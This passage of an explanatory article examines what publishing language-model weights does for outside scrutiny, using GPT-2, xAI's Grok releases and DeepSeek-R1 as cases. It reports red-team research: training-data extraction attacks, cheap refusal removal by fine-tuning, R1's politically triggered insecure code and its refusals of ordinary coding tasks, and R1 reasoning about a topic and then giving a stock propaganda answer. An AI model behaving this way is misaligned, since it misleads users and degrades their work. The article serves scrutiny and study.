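# Releasing a language model's weights in answer to demands for transparency, and what it does for scrutiny

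## What a weight release makes public, and the first dispute over one

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the likely next word or fragment of a word. Most people use one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, whose developer keeps the model on its own computers. Other developers publish their models for anyone to download. Since 2019, researchers, companies and users have argued over which practice is better, usually as a debate about "openness". That word conflates access to the model's weights (the numbers inside it), transparency about how the developer made it, and scrutiny, meaning examination by people the developer does not control, who make their findings public. A developer can release the weights without explaining how it produced them, and even if it publishes everything, outsiders may not examine the model closely.

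The numbers are the model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Training produces them. The developer's software predicts the next word in a huge body of text, compares its prediction with the real word, and adjusts all the weights slightly to make the right word more likely next time. After an enormous number of repetitions, the developer has a file of numbers that, together with the code to run them, makes up the trained model.

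### The parts of a release

A developer that decides to publish a model has several things it could put out, and it can choose among them:

- the weights themselves;
- a licence, which sets the terms on which others may use them;
- running code, which loads the weights and generates text;
- training code, which produced the weights;
- the training data;
- checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intermediate stages of training;
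- the system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer's own product places ahead of each conversation;
- test results, often in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and known risks.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer keeps everything else private. The developer of a fully open model also releases the training data and training code, and usually the checkpoints. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's app or programming interface.

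The phrase "open source" sits awkwardly across these categories. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) carries over to AI the four freedoms of the software movement, which are to use, study, modify and share a work without asking permission. To count as Open Source AI under the Initiative's definition, a model needs published weights, the code that trained it, and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer built that data. The "either" matters, because a model can meet the definition while its data stays private, and so Open Source AI is a slightly looser category than fully open. Even the looser standard is rare among prominent models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Initiative asks for. (Mozilla prints the ten points of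 the Initiative's older definition for software next to that count, which invites confusion, since the data requirement belongs to the AI definition.)

### What outsiders can do with the weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights has white-box access, which means they can read and change the model's internals as well as see its inputs and outputs. Someone with black-box access sees only the inputs and outputs.

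With the weights, researchers can read a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes between a prompt and an answer. Researchers who try to explain a model's behaviour from the inside study these values, which a chat window does not show. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call weights essential for several kinds of research on interpretability, security and safety.

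People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further on new examples to change its weights and behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own records without sending them to anyone. Fine-tuning can also reverse refusal training, which developers use to make a model decline harmful requests but which doesn't delete what the model knows. This reversal, called refusal removal, can be done cheaply by anyone with the weights. Before release, a developer can run a worst-case fine-tuning test, deliberately training its own model for harm to see how dangerous it becomes. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of closed models, but Kapoor and colleagues found those services more restrictive and more expensive.

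Outsiders can also run the model without the filters that a developer adds to its product. This matters for some legitimate research. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that simulated human behaviour online, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. A downloaded model also stays the same, so a researcher can repeat a test a year later on exactly the same version. Companies regularly retire their closed models, and tests on those models can then no longer be replicated.

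Published weights cannot be read the way published source code can, though people often compare the two. Programmers write source code in statements that other programmers can follow, so a careful reader can find a line that copies a user's password to a distant server. Training sets a model's weights all together through countless small adjustments, and in general no single number stands for a fact or a rule. An outsider who wants to know whether a model can recite somebody's phone number cannot search the file for the digits, so he has to run the model many times and study the output. Activations give some further clues, but the Open Source Initiative points out that nobody can establish why a model produced a certain output from the weights alone, without the training code and information about the data. Published data also makes other experiments possible. In one on Ai2's Olmo, researchers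 added new information to the training text and watched the model memorise or forget it.

### What the developer gives up

The developer of a closed model handles every request on servers it controls, so it can watch for abuse, ban accounts, tighten filters quickly or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights ends most of that control, and the developer receives no logs from copies running on private machines. Kapoor and colleagues note, as a partial exception, that many people run open models through commercial hosting companies, and that a developer could arrange some monitoring with those hosts.

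Patching has the same problem. A developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it and the old one keeps working. The developer cannot recall the weights either, because users can pass copies to each other even after the official download page has gone. Licences do little to make up for this loss of control. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use of its models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. A developer may not even get to choose when the weights become public. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that they leaked 12 days after the hosted launch.

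Researchers have also broken the safeguards on closed models, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against treating a restricted release as a zero-risk baseline.

### Marginal risk

That warning leads to the most useful idea in the debate. An open-weight model that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger to a world full of lock-picking videos. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, search engines and other tools already allow. Kapoor and colleagues borrowed from threat modelling in computer security to build a six-step procedure for assessing it, and tried the procedure on automated searches for security holes in software:

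1. Identify the threat: which misuse, by what method, and by whom with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long used "fuzzers", programs that bombard software with odd inputs until it breaks.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies run the same tools on their own systems, protect them in layers, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
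4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated such searches with an open model. They also doubted that a closed developer could reliably tell an attacker's request from a defender's.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against whatever risk is new. Language models can improve fuzzers too, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
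6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. This analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not upset the balance between attack and defence.

In February 2024, they concluded that the marginal risk was low. That conclusion is no more reliable than the assumption in step six.

The procedure does not always favour release. The paper also applied it to sexual images of real people made without their consent, and found considerable marginal risk and few plausible defences. People had made such images for years with Photoshop and face-swapping tools, but open image models let non-experts make them of a specific person on a laptop or phone, and users can easily get around the models' guardrails.

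When the authors compared seven earlier studies of misuse with the six steps of their framework, they judged six of the studies incomplete. The dangers those six described may still be real, but the studies could not, by themselves, establish that open models made them worse. The authors admit that the framework has no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

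### Four demands that share a name

People who ask a developer to "open" a model may be asking for quite different things.

Having a model's weights helps journalists and auditors test how it behaves if they suspect that it is biased or that its maker has misdescribed it. But the weights don't show where the training data came from, who labelled it or how much energy the training took. Kapoor and colleagues stress that releasing weights makes some kinds of transparency possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will provide that transparency.

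Others want to study the model and have no particular suspicion of its maker. How useful the weights are to them depends on the research question. Researchers need little else to study activations, but to study how a model amplifies the biases in its training text, they also need that text.

A larger group wants to use and modify the model freely. They may want to build a product on it, run it where confidential data cannot leave the building, or decide for themselves what it may talk about. Weights with a permissive licence are nearly all they need, and most would never read documentation about the training data.

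Other people want a model to remain available, such as scientists who need to repeat experiments or users attached to a particular chatbot. Releasing the weights meets this demand completely because nobody can take back the copies, which is also the property that worries security analysts most.

A developer that publishes weights in response to a demand for inspection may therefore have mostly helped people who wanted a free model. Whether it has also helped inspectors depends on what they needed to know and whether they examine the weights.

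### GPT-2, a case from 2019

GPT-2 led to the first big public dispute over withholding a model's weights, and nearly every argument in later disputes already appears in that one. The model itself is now outdated, and Willison (2024) put the cost of training one of its class from scratch at around $20.

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* presented a model with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The model wrote coherent paragraphs on almost any prompt, though OpenAI admitted that a good sample took a few tries. OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the data, the training code and the full model's weights. It said it worried that people would use the model to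 write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure it was right, and conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time for discussion.

In May OpenAI turned the experiment into a staged release, in which it would publish successively larger versions and study the effects of each before releasing the next. The smallest version, with 124 million weights, had come out in February. The 355 million version followed in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version in November. (OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower figures for the first three.) Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the larger versions privately, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface.

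The critics wanted the full model at once. Hugh Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that society can do nothing about the destructive kind except restrict it, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once everybody knows what it can do, so publicity is the better defence. He added that researchers progress by building on each other's code, and that nobody can tell honest claims from false ones without a way to verify extraordinary results. His own article illustrates the verification problem. He criticised the quality of GPT-2's unselected output, then had to print a correction because he had linked to the wrong page of samples, and the right ones were much closer to those OpenAI had showcased. Zhang did accept a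 short delay, provided OpenAI committed to a date.

*OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, also published in The Gradient, replied that the Photoshop comparison fails because fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The two sides disagreed mainly about how fast the public learns to distrust a new kind of fake, and neither had data on that.

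Outsiders soon tested the premise that withholding the model would keep it scarce. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of the same size and announced that he would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. In an *Addendum* on the model's quality, he wrote that releasing it would not have had the impact of the original but might have had some, and that publishing it would undermine his message either way. Two students at Brown University did put their replica's weights online, before OpenAI had published its own largest version. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being difficult to replicate. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, they wanted to show that this kind of work did not take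 a rich, elite laboratory.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or documentation for doing so and no actual instances. OpenAI's monitoring method limits what this finding can prove. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI watched public forums and websites with a history of spreading disinformation, where the people it saw had little technical understanding. The paper acknowledges that a government or a competent criminal group would not have planned its work in such places.

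Misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of the four partners, fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts and got usable synthetic propaganda for each. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's news stories out of 10, and the full model scored 6.91 against 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI cited that small difference as a reason to release the full model. This was marginal-risk reasoning before the term was common. The Brown replica strengthened it, because by November a determined propagandist could download another 1.5-billion-weight model whatever OpenAI did. The same reasoning hardly applies to February, when the full model had no public equivalent.

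The best-known discovery about GPT-2 came a year after the dispute and concerned the model's training data, not spam or propaganda. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) asked whether the model had memorised parts of its training text word for word. The common view was that it had not, because it predicted unseen text almost as well as text from its training set.

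They first had the full model generate 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). A third of these started from nothing. Another third began with extra randomness that faded after the first 20 tokens, which gave more varied openings, and the rest continued a few words taken from web pages. Then they looked for passages that the model found suspiciously predictable. The standard measure is perplexity,

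$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the passage and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to token number $i$ once it has seen the tokens before it. Low perplexity means that the model expected nearly every token. On its own the measure mostly turned up dull text, such as the same phrase over and over. So the authors also compared it with other yardsticks, among them the smaller GPT-2 models and zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. A passage that zlib cannot compress much, but that GPT-2 finds easy to predict, is a good candidate for memorised text.

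The researchers combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it, and took 100 passages from each of the 18 combinations. They searched the web for exact matches and sent all 1,800 passages to OpenAI to compare with the training data. They confirmed 604 (33.5%) as memorised. In the best combination, which used web-page openings as prompts and zlib for ranking, 67% of the passages were memorised. Of the 604, 46 named individuals in text other than news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. Some of the memorised text appeared in only one document in the training set. Larger versions of the model memorised more than smaller ones.

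Published weights made this work easier. The team could sample as much as it liked without asking anyone, and could use the smaller published models for comparison. It chose GPT-2 because the model was public and its data came from the public web, which kept the harm low. But the attack was black-box, so it used the probabilities the model assigns to text and not the weights. OpenAI had not published the training data, so only OpenAI could confirm the matches. Two of the twelve authors worked there. A follow-up, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), extended the work to 17 open and semi-closed models. It also extracted memorised training data from ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI has never released, with an attack based on repeating a token.

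## Grok: weights published in answer to charges of secrecy

In the last days of February 2024, five years after critics of GPT-2's staged release had wanted OpenAI to publish more, Elon Musk made the same complaint in a lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk had co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left three years later, and started a competitor, xAI, whose chatbot Grok is available on the social network X. According to Quartz, he alleged breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and unfair business practices, arguing that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft betrayed its founding commitment to put humanity before profit. He called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft and asked the court to make it open its research and technology to the public.

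OpenAI replied within days, in a blog post of 5 March that accused Musk of suing once OpenAI had started to make meaningful progress without him (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI pushes back on Musk after lawsuit*). It also published old emails in which Musk seemed to accept that OpenAI would have a for-profit subsidiary and keep some of its research private, according to Data Phoenix's *xAI is releasing the base model weights and network architecture of Grok-1*.

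Musk's own chatbot was closed too. Reuters' *Elon Musk takes another swing at OpenAI, makes xAI's Grok chatbot open-source* (2024) reported on 11 March that Musk had announced xAI would open Grok that week. When a follower replied that OpenAI should do the same, Musk wrote "OpenAI is a lie", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk to make Grok chatbot open-source, taking swipe at OpenAI*. The timing suggests that xAI published the model at least partly to strengthen Musk's side of the quarrel.

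Musk's quarrel with OpenAI went on for years. Futurism counted four legal filings by him against the company in 2024 alone. A federal jury eventually rejected a $150 billion suit in which he accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. The jurors found that he had sued too late, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI owed the public its models.

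### Grok-1, March 2024

xAI announced Grok-1 on 17 March in *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024). The model has 314 billion weights, about 200 times as many as the full GPT-2. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that the network contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Grok-1 uses two of its eight experts at a time, so only about a quarter of the weights are used for any given token, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI releases Grok-1, the largest open source mixture-of-experts model* (2024) explains. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts and all eight have to stay loaded. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, put the download at 318 gigabytes and estimated that running the model would take about 320 gigabytes of memory on graphics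 chips (GPUs), far more than home computers have.

xAI released the code and the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. This was generous. OpenAI had published no large language model since GPT-2, and The Decoder called Grok-1 the largest mixture-of-experts model yet released openly.

Grok-1 was a base model, not the chatbot that people were using. A base model has finished only the first stage of training, next-word prediction. Companies then train the model further on conversations and human ratings to make it answer questions and follow instructions. xAI said that the published checkpoint came from the end of the first stage, in October 2023, and that it had not tuned the model for dialogue. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or may carry on as though the question were the opening of a magazine article. Data Phoenix concluded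 that xAI had only partly kept Musk's promise, since paying subscribers on X were using a tuned version that xAI had not released.

xAI said almost nothing about the training data. Willison could find only the phrase "a large amount of text data". The repository, xAI's *Grok-1*, contains example code for loading and running the model, while the company described its training software only as a custom system. The Decoder nevertheless called the release "fully Open Source". It would not meet the Open Source Initiative's later definition.

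The release made some misuse possible in principle. The base model had no refusal training, so a propagandist would have had no safeguards to remove, and the Apache 2.0 license sets no rules about acceptable use. The main obstacle to misuse was the price of the hardware.

### Grok 2.5, August 2025

xAI kept its next models closed for a while. When it launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it said it would open Grok 2 once the new model was running stably, which it expected to take a few months, according to Tweakers' *xAI brengt AI-model Grok 3 uit voor betalende abonnees*. Futurism called Musk's position hypocritical that week, since Grok-1 was still the only model he had opened.

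xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August. *Elon Musk says xAI has open sourced Grok 2.5* (Ha, 2025) quotes Musk calling it "our best model last year" and promising to release Grok 3 the same way in about six months. xAI's download page, *Grok 2*, uses the older name and describes a model that the company trained and used in 2024. The model has about 270 billion weights, in files that take up roughly 500 gigabytes. xAI's instructions call for eight GPUs, each with more than 40 gigabytes of memory, even after the software has compressed the model to about one byte per weight.

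This time xAI published the tuned model, so outsiders received something much closer to what people had used on X, but little else. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* (2026) found no training data, training code, base weights or technical paper. Its reviewers noted that the model card, where developers normally describe a model's tests and limits, explained only how to run it. Anyone applying Kapoor and colleagues' six steps for assessing marginal risk to Grok 2.5 would have had to do the whole analysis themselves.

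The licence was also stricter than the one for Grok-1. In the version that xAI (2025) revised that November, the main terms are as follows:

- Research and non-commercial use are free, and commercial use is allowed if the user follows xAI's acceptable use policy.
- Nobody may use the model or its outputs to train another general-purpose AI model, apart from fine-tuning Grok itself.
- Anyone who distributes the model or a product built on it must display "Powered by xAI".
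- The user is responsible for suitable safety measures, including filters and human oversight.
- xAI can revoke the permission. Anyone who breaks the terms loses it at once and has to delete every copy.

Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* wrongly called the licence non-commercial. The licence's terms on outputs are hard to reconcile. One clause forbids training other models on the outputs, but according to a later one, the agreement puts no restrictions on their use.

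The termination clause matters most for scrutiny. A user also loses the licence by joining a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a copyright or patent, unless the other side sued first. Suppose a newspaper downloads Grok 2.5, uses the methods that Carlini and colleagues tried on GPT-2, and finds its articles in the model. If it sues, it must stop using the model and delete its copy. Its lawyers might still obtain the evidence through the court, but the term is odd for a release that Musk presented as a step towards openness.

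Commentators criticised both the licence terms and the open-source label. Ha quotes Tim Kellogg, an AI engineer, who described the licence as "custom with some anti-competitive terms". *No, Grok 2.5 has not been open-sourced. Here's how you can tell* (2025) accused Musk of "open-washing", or calling something open source when it falls short of that standard.

The six months Musk had given for opening Grok 3 ended in February 2026. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that he answered "Yes" that month when a user on X asked whether xAI would open the model. By July users were complaining that the date had passed. 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open sourcing Grok 3*, a minor source but the most direct one on this point, describes the model as still available mainly through proprietary interfaces. Grok 3 would now be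 an old model even if xAI opened it immediately. xAI released Grok 4.5 that July, and by November, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, Musk was discussing the training of Grok 4.8.

### What the weights let outsiders check

Grok's owner has strong political opinions, which raises the question of whether his company has steered the chatbot towards them. Researchers could investigate this by comparing a base model with the tuned version of the same model, because the differences between them come from the later training. But xAI has published only the base model for Grok-1 and only the tuned version for Grok 2.5. Outsiders can measure the political lean of Grok 2.5's answers, but they can't easily tell how much of it xAI added and how much was already in the training text.

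Plenty of other work needs only the weights. A researcher can read Grok 2.5's activations, count how often it refuses, or try to make it recite private information. The model's size alone would not keep researchers away, since a server with eight GPUs is ordinary equipment in a well-funded university laboratory. Hobbyists are worse placed. A user in a forum discussion, *xAI has open sourced Grok 2.5*, remarked that "open source" means little when the hardware is prohibitively expensive, and for them that is true.

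Many open models are available from hosting companies for a small fee per request, but the download page for Grok 2.5 lists no such company, which makes casual study harder. 92 users had asked for one. The page also shows 9,066 downloads in a month, seven fine-tuned versions and ten compressed ones. Downloads are a poor measure of scrutiny because one person may download the files several times and another may never open them, but the figures suggest that many more people downloaded the model than built on it.

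Grok 2.5's age probably matters more than its size. Beebom's article on the release already ranked four Chinese model families, including DeepSeek and Kimi, as the leading open-weight models. A researcher who needed a strong open model for an experiment had better choices, often with more documentation. The main reason to pick Grok 2.5 was curiosity about Grok itself, and that reason weakens every time xAI changes the product.

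xAI's practice has a reasonable defence. A company that publishes last year's model gives away something of value while keeping the commercial advantage of its newest one, and most of its American competitors had not done even that with their retired chatbots. (People who want OpenAI to publish GPT-4o have used Grok as a precedent.) Old weights also suit research on language models in general, where it matters little whose product the model once was. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) presents the policy as a commitment to transparency and to faster development through community access. The second half of that claim is easier to accept than the first, since developers can build on Grok 2.5 without knowing anything about how xAI made it.

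### The system prompts

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up the "white genocide" conspiracy theory in replies to unrelated questions. xAI then published the chatbot's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. In July Grok produced a series of antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler".

The published weights did not help explain either episode. The only weights available at the time were from Grok-1, a base model whose training had ended in October 2023. The weights of Grok 2.5 came out a month after the second episode, but that model also predated both episodes, so neither release contained the model that produced "MechaHitler".

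The prompts belonged to the product that people were using. They are also short and in ordinary English, so a journalist can read them without special hardware. In July, an outsider could read the published prompt to check whether xAI's instructions encouraged provocative answers. GitHub keeps earlier versions of a file, so the outsider could also see whether xAI had recently changed the wording, if the company kept the public copy up to date. If a sentence looked suspicious, the outsider could give another model the same questions with and without it and compare the answers. Since August, outsiders have been able to run that test on Grok 2.5, which is a good use for old weights, although a newer Grok might react differently.

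A chatbot's answers depend not only on its prompt but also on the later stages of training and any posts or web pages that the product feeds into the conversation. Outsiders who found nothing wrong in the prompt would have known to look elsewhere, but not where. They also could not confirm from GitHub that the published prompt was the one running on xAI's servers. If an employee or another piece of software had inserted a further instruction, the company's internal records would have shown it, but outsiders could not see those records.

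Even so, the prompts bore directly on the question people were asking that summer, which 318 gigabytes of old weights did not.

### Grok Build

A later incident, involving source code rather than weights, supports the same point. In May 2026 xAI introduced Grok Build, a command-line tool that reads, edits and runs a programmer's code. According to Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026), researchers found that early versions copied whole code repositories, including private data, to the company's servers without users' explicit consent. They found this while Grok Build's source code was still private.

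xAI disputed part of the criticism. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, the company said the early version kept data by default for most users but had respected the choice of anyone who turned uploading off. It switched off default retention on 12 July, and Musk promised to delete everything it had collected. On 15 July it published the tool's code under Apache 2.0, presumably, Willison thought, to win back trust. Musk also pledged to open the entire codebase of X, as Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash*, reported the same day.

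This release did give inspectors something they could examine. Grok Build is ordinary software, so a programmer can find where the code sends files over the network. The published code was also the current version of a tool people were using that week. But the code on a user's computer can't show whether xAI deleted the files on its servers.

The published code covers the tool's main loop, its interface and its extensions. xAI says that fully local use requires "your own inference", meaning a model that the user runs. Infobae's claim that developers could now run the tool on their own machines, with no risk of their code reaching outside servers and no limit except their hardware, is therefore true only if they supply another model. Anyone who wants to use Grok 4.5 still has to send code to xAI and trust the company with it.

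## DeepSeek-R1: what outsiders found once they had the weights

Unlike xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its best model, DeepSeek-R1, while it was new, in January 2025. No public campaign had asked it to. R1 performed about as well as o1, a leading closed model from OpenAI, and had reportedly cost far less to develop. Investors were so shocked that the chip company Nvidia had the largest one-day loss in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI, a university research institute. Academics, security companies and the US government then examined R1 far more closely than outsiders had examined Grok.

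R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Users can read these steps. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion weights that it had published a month earlier.

DeepSeek released R1's weights under a permissive licence that allows commercial use, along with a technical report on its training method. It also released six smaller "distilled" models, made by training existing open-weight Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples to teach them R1's way of reasoning. The distilled models run on much cheaper hardware than the full one. People often call them "R1" as well, which has confused discussion of what R1 does.

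DeepSeek kept the training data and training code private, so R1 is an open-weight model but not a fully open one. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces a company statement that V3's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but the statement is too vague for anyone to check.

### Filters on the server and refusals in the weights

Users soon noticed that R1 avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the status of Taiwan. This could have come from the filters on DeepSeek's servers or from the model's training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how the filters monitor prompts and answers in the official app and can interrupt or overwrite a reply. An outsider can separate the two causes by downloading the weights and running R1 on another computer, where DeepSeek's server filters are absent but any trained-in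 avoidance remains. Outsiders can't easily make this distinction with a closed model.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 remained when people ran the model locally. Early reports got this wrong, including *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written in February, which claimed that the censorship seemed to disappear.

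The researchers wanted questions that R1 avoids and other models answer. An existing set of 1,156 prompts on Chinese political topics didn't suit this, because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, mostly for ordinary safety reasons. So the researchers took sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed every question that any of three other models flagged as unsafe, then kept the remaining ones that R1 censored, which left 10,030. R1 skipped its reasoning on all of these. In 97.3% of cases it gave a stock answer praising China or repeating its official position, and in the rest it refused outright.

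The researchers chose the 10,030 questions because R1 censored them, so the set can't be used to measure how often R1 censors. In a second test, they generated 30 new questions in each of 96 sensitive categories, and R1 censored every question in 66 of the categories. Even in the least affected category, the Great Leap Forward, it censored two thirds. When the researchers translated the original 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

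They also put the original questions to DeepSeek's other models. V3, hosted by Microsoft, censored 13.4% of them, and none of the six distilled models censored more than 0.3%. These rates are lower than R1's partly because the researchers had picked questions that R1 in particular avoided. But the difference is large enough to suggest that DeepSeek added much of the censorship while turning V3 into R1. The distilled models' low rates may also explain the mistake in February, if the people who ran "R1" at home were running one of those models.

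This study required published weights. The researchers did not need their own hardware for every test, but hosts other than DeepSeek can offer the models only because DeepSeek published the weights.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested R1 without using its weights. They sent it 646 censored news topics in Chinese through DeepSeek's own API and compared the chain of thought with the final answer. Twelve topics produced no reply, and for four of these the server returned the error "Content Exists Risk". In another 72 cases (11.1%), R1 reasoned about the topic but gave an answer containing none of its keywords. None of the 20 comparison topics unrelated to China had either problem. Qiu and colleagues report that R1 tended to drop references to government accountability, transparency and civic mobilisation.

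The keyword test is crude, because it would pass a patriotic stock answer that contained the word "Taiwan" and fail an honest answer that used synonyms. The method also did not establish whether the model or DeepSeek's server had removed the missing material. Still, it revealed a pattern that someone reading only the final answers would have missed. The study depended on R1's visible reasoning, which a developer can show or hide whether or not it publishes the weights.

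### Retraining the model to answer

Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, used the weights to change R1. It identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, fine-tuned the model to answer them, and published the result as R1-1776. When Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to this version, it censored none of them.

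An uncensored answer can still be wrong. Naseh and colleagues also found a way to make the original R1 answer most of the questions, and used two OpenAI models to judge whether its answers or those of R1-1776, Perplexity's version, were more accurate. GPT-4.1 rated the original R1 more accurate in 58% of comparisons, and o3 in 62.5%. In one answer, according to GPT-4.1, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The judging models may also have made mistakes, but the result is a reason not to treat R1-1776 as a neutral version of R1.

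Perplexity could not have published a corrected R1 without the weights, but access to weights also lets people remove a model's refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Misusers may not have needed to do this to R1, because its refusals of harmful requests turned out to be weak.

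### Political wording and insecure code

Programmers increasingly let language models write code. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested whether R1 wrote worse code when a prompt mentioned something politically sensitive in China. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the test, which CrowdStrike ran using the full model's weights rather than through a DeepSeek service.

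CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and introduced each with 121 different wordings. The plain wording told the model that it was an assistant that generates code. Others added a customer or place irrelevant to the task, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model then graded the code for security. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

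R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases with the plain wording and 27.2% when the prompt placed the customer's industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%. R1 answered each wording 250 times, so the difference is about 20 additional flawed programs. Among 120 altered wordings, a few gaps of that size could arise by chance, and CrowdStrike gives a rate only for the Tibet example. CrowdStrike also reports more broadly that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure. That finding is harder to dismiss as chance, but outsiders would need the complete results to judge how strong the effect is.

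The refusals are clearer evidence. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In its chain of thought, R1 sometimes noted that the group was sensitive, drafted a detailed plan for the program, and then refused in its final answer. CrowdStrike says it could read this reasoning because the model was open, but Qiu and colleagues had read R1's reasoning through the ordinary interface. The weights helped by letting CrowdStrike run the bare model, which ruled out a filter on DeepSeek's servers as the cause of the refusals.

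It also tested the 70-billion-weight distilled model based on Llama and found similar and often stronger biases. Naseh and colleagues had found almost no censorship in that same model. Both results may be right, since the first concerns programming and the second direct political questions, but together they make it harder to say what distillation passes on.

CrowdStrike does not claim to know why R1 writes insecure code, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained it to do so on purpose. CrowdStrike's best guess is that training the model to follow the Communist Party's positions taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association affected unrelated work. To test that, researchers would want to see the political training examples and ideally train a copy of the model without them, but DeepSeek has not published those examples.

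### The US government's evaluation

On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The models were DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (a May 2025 revision of R1), and V3.1, and the American GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Opus 4, and gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released after R1's success.

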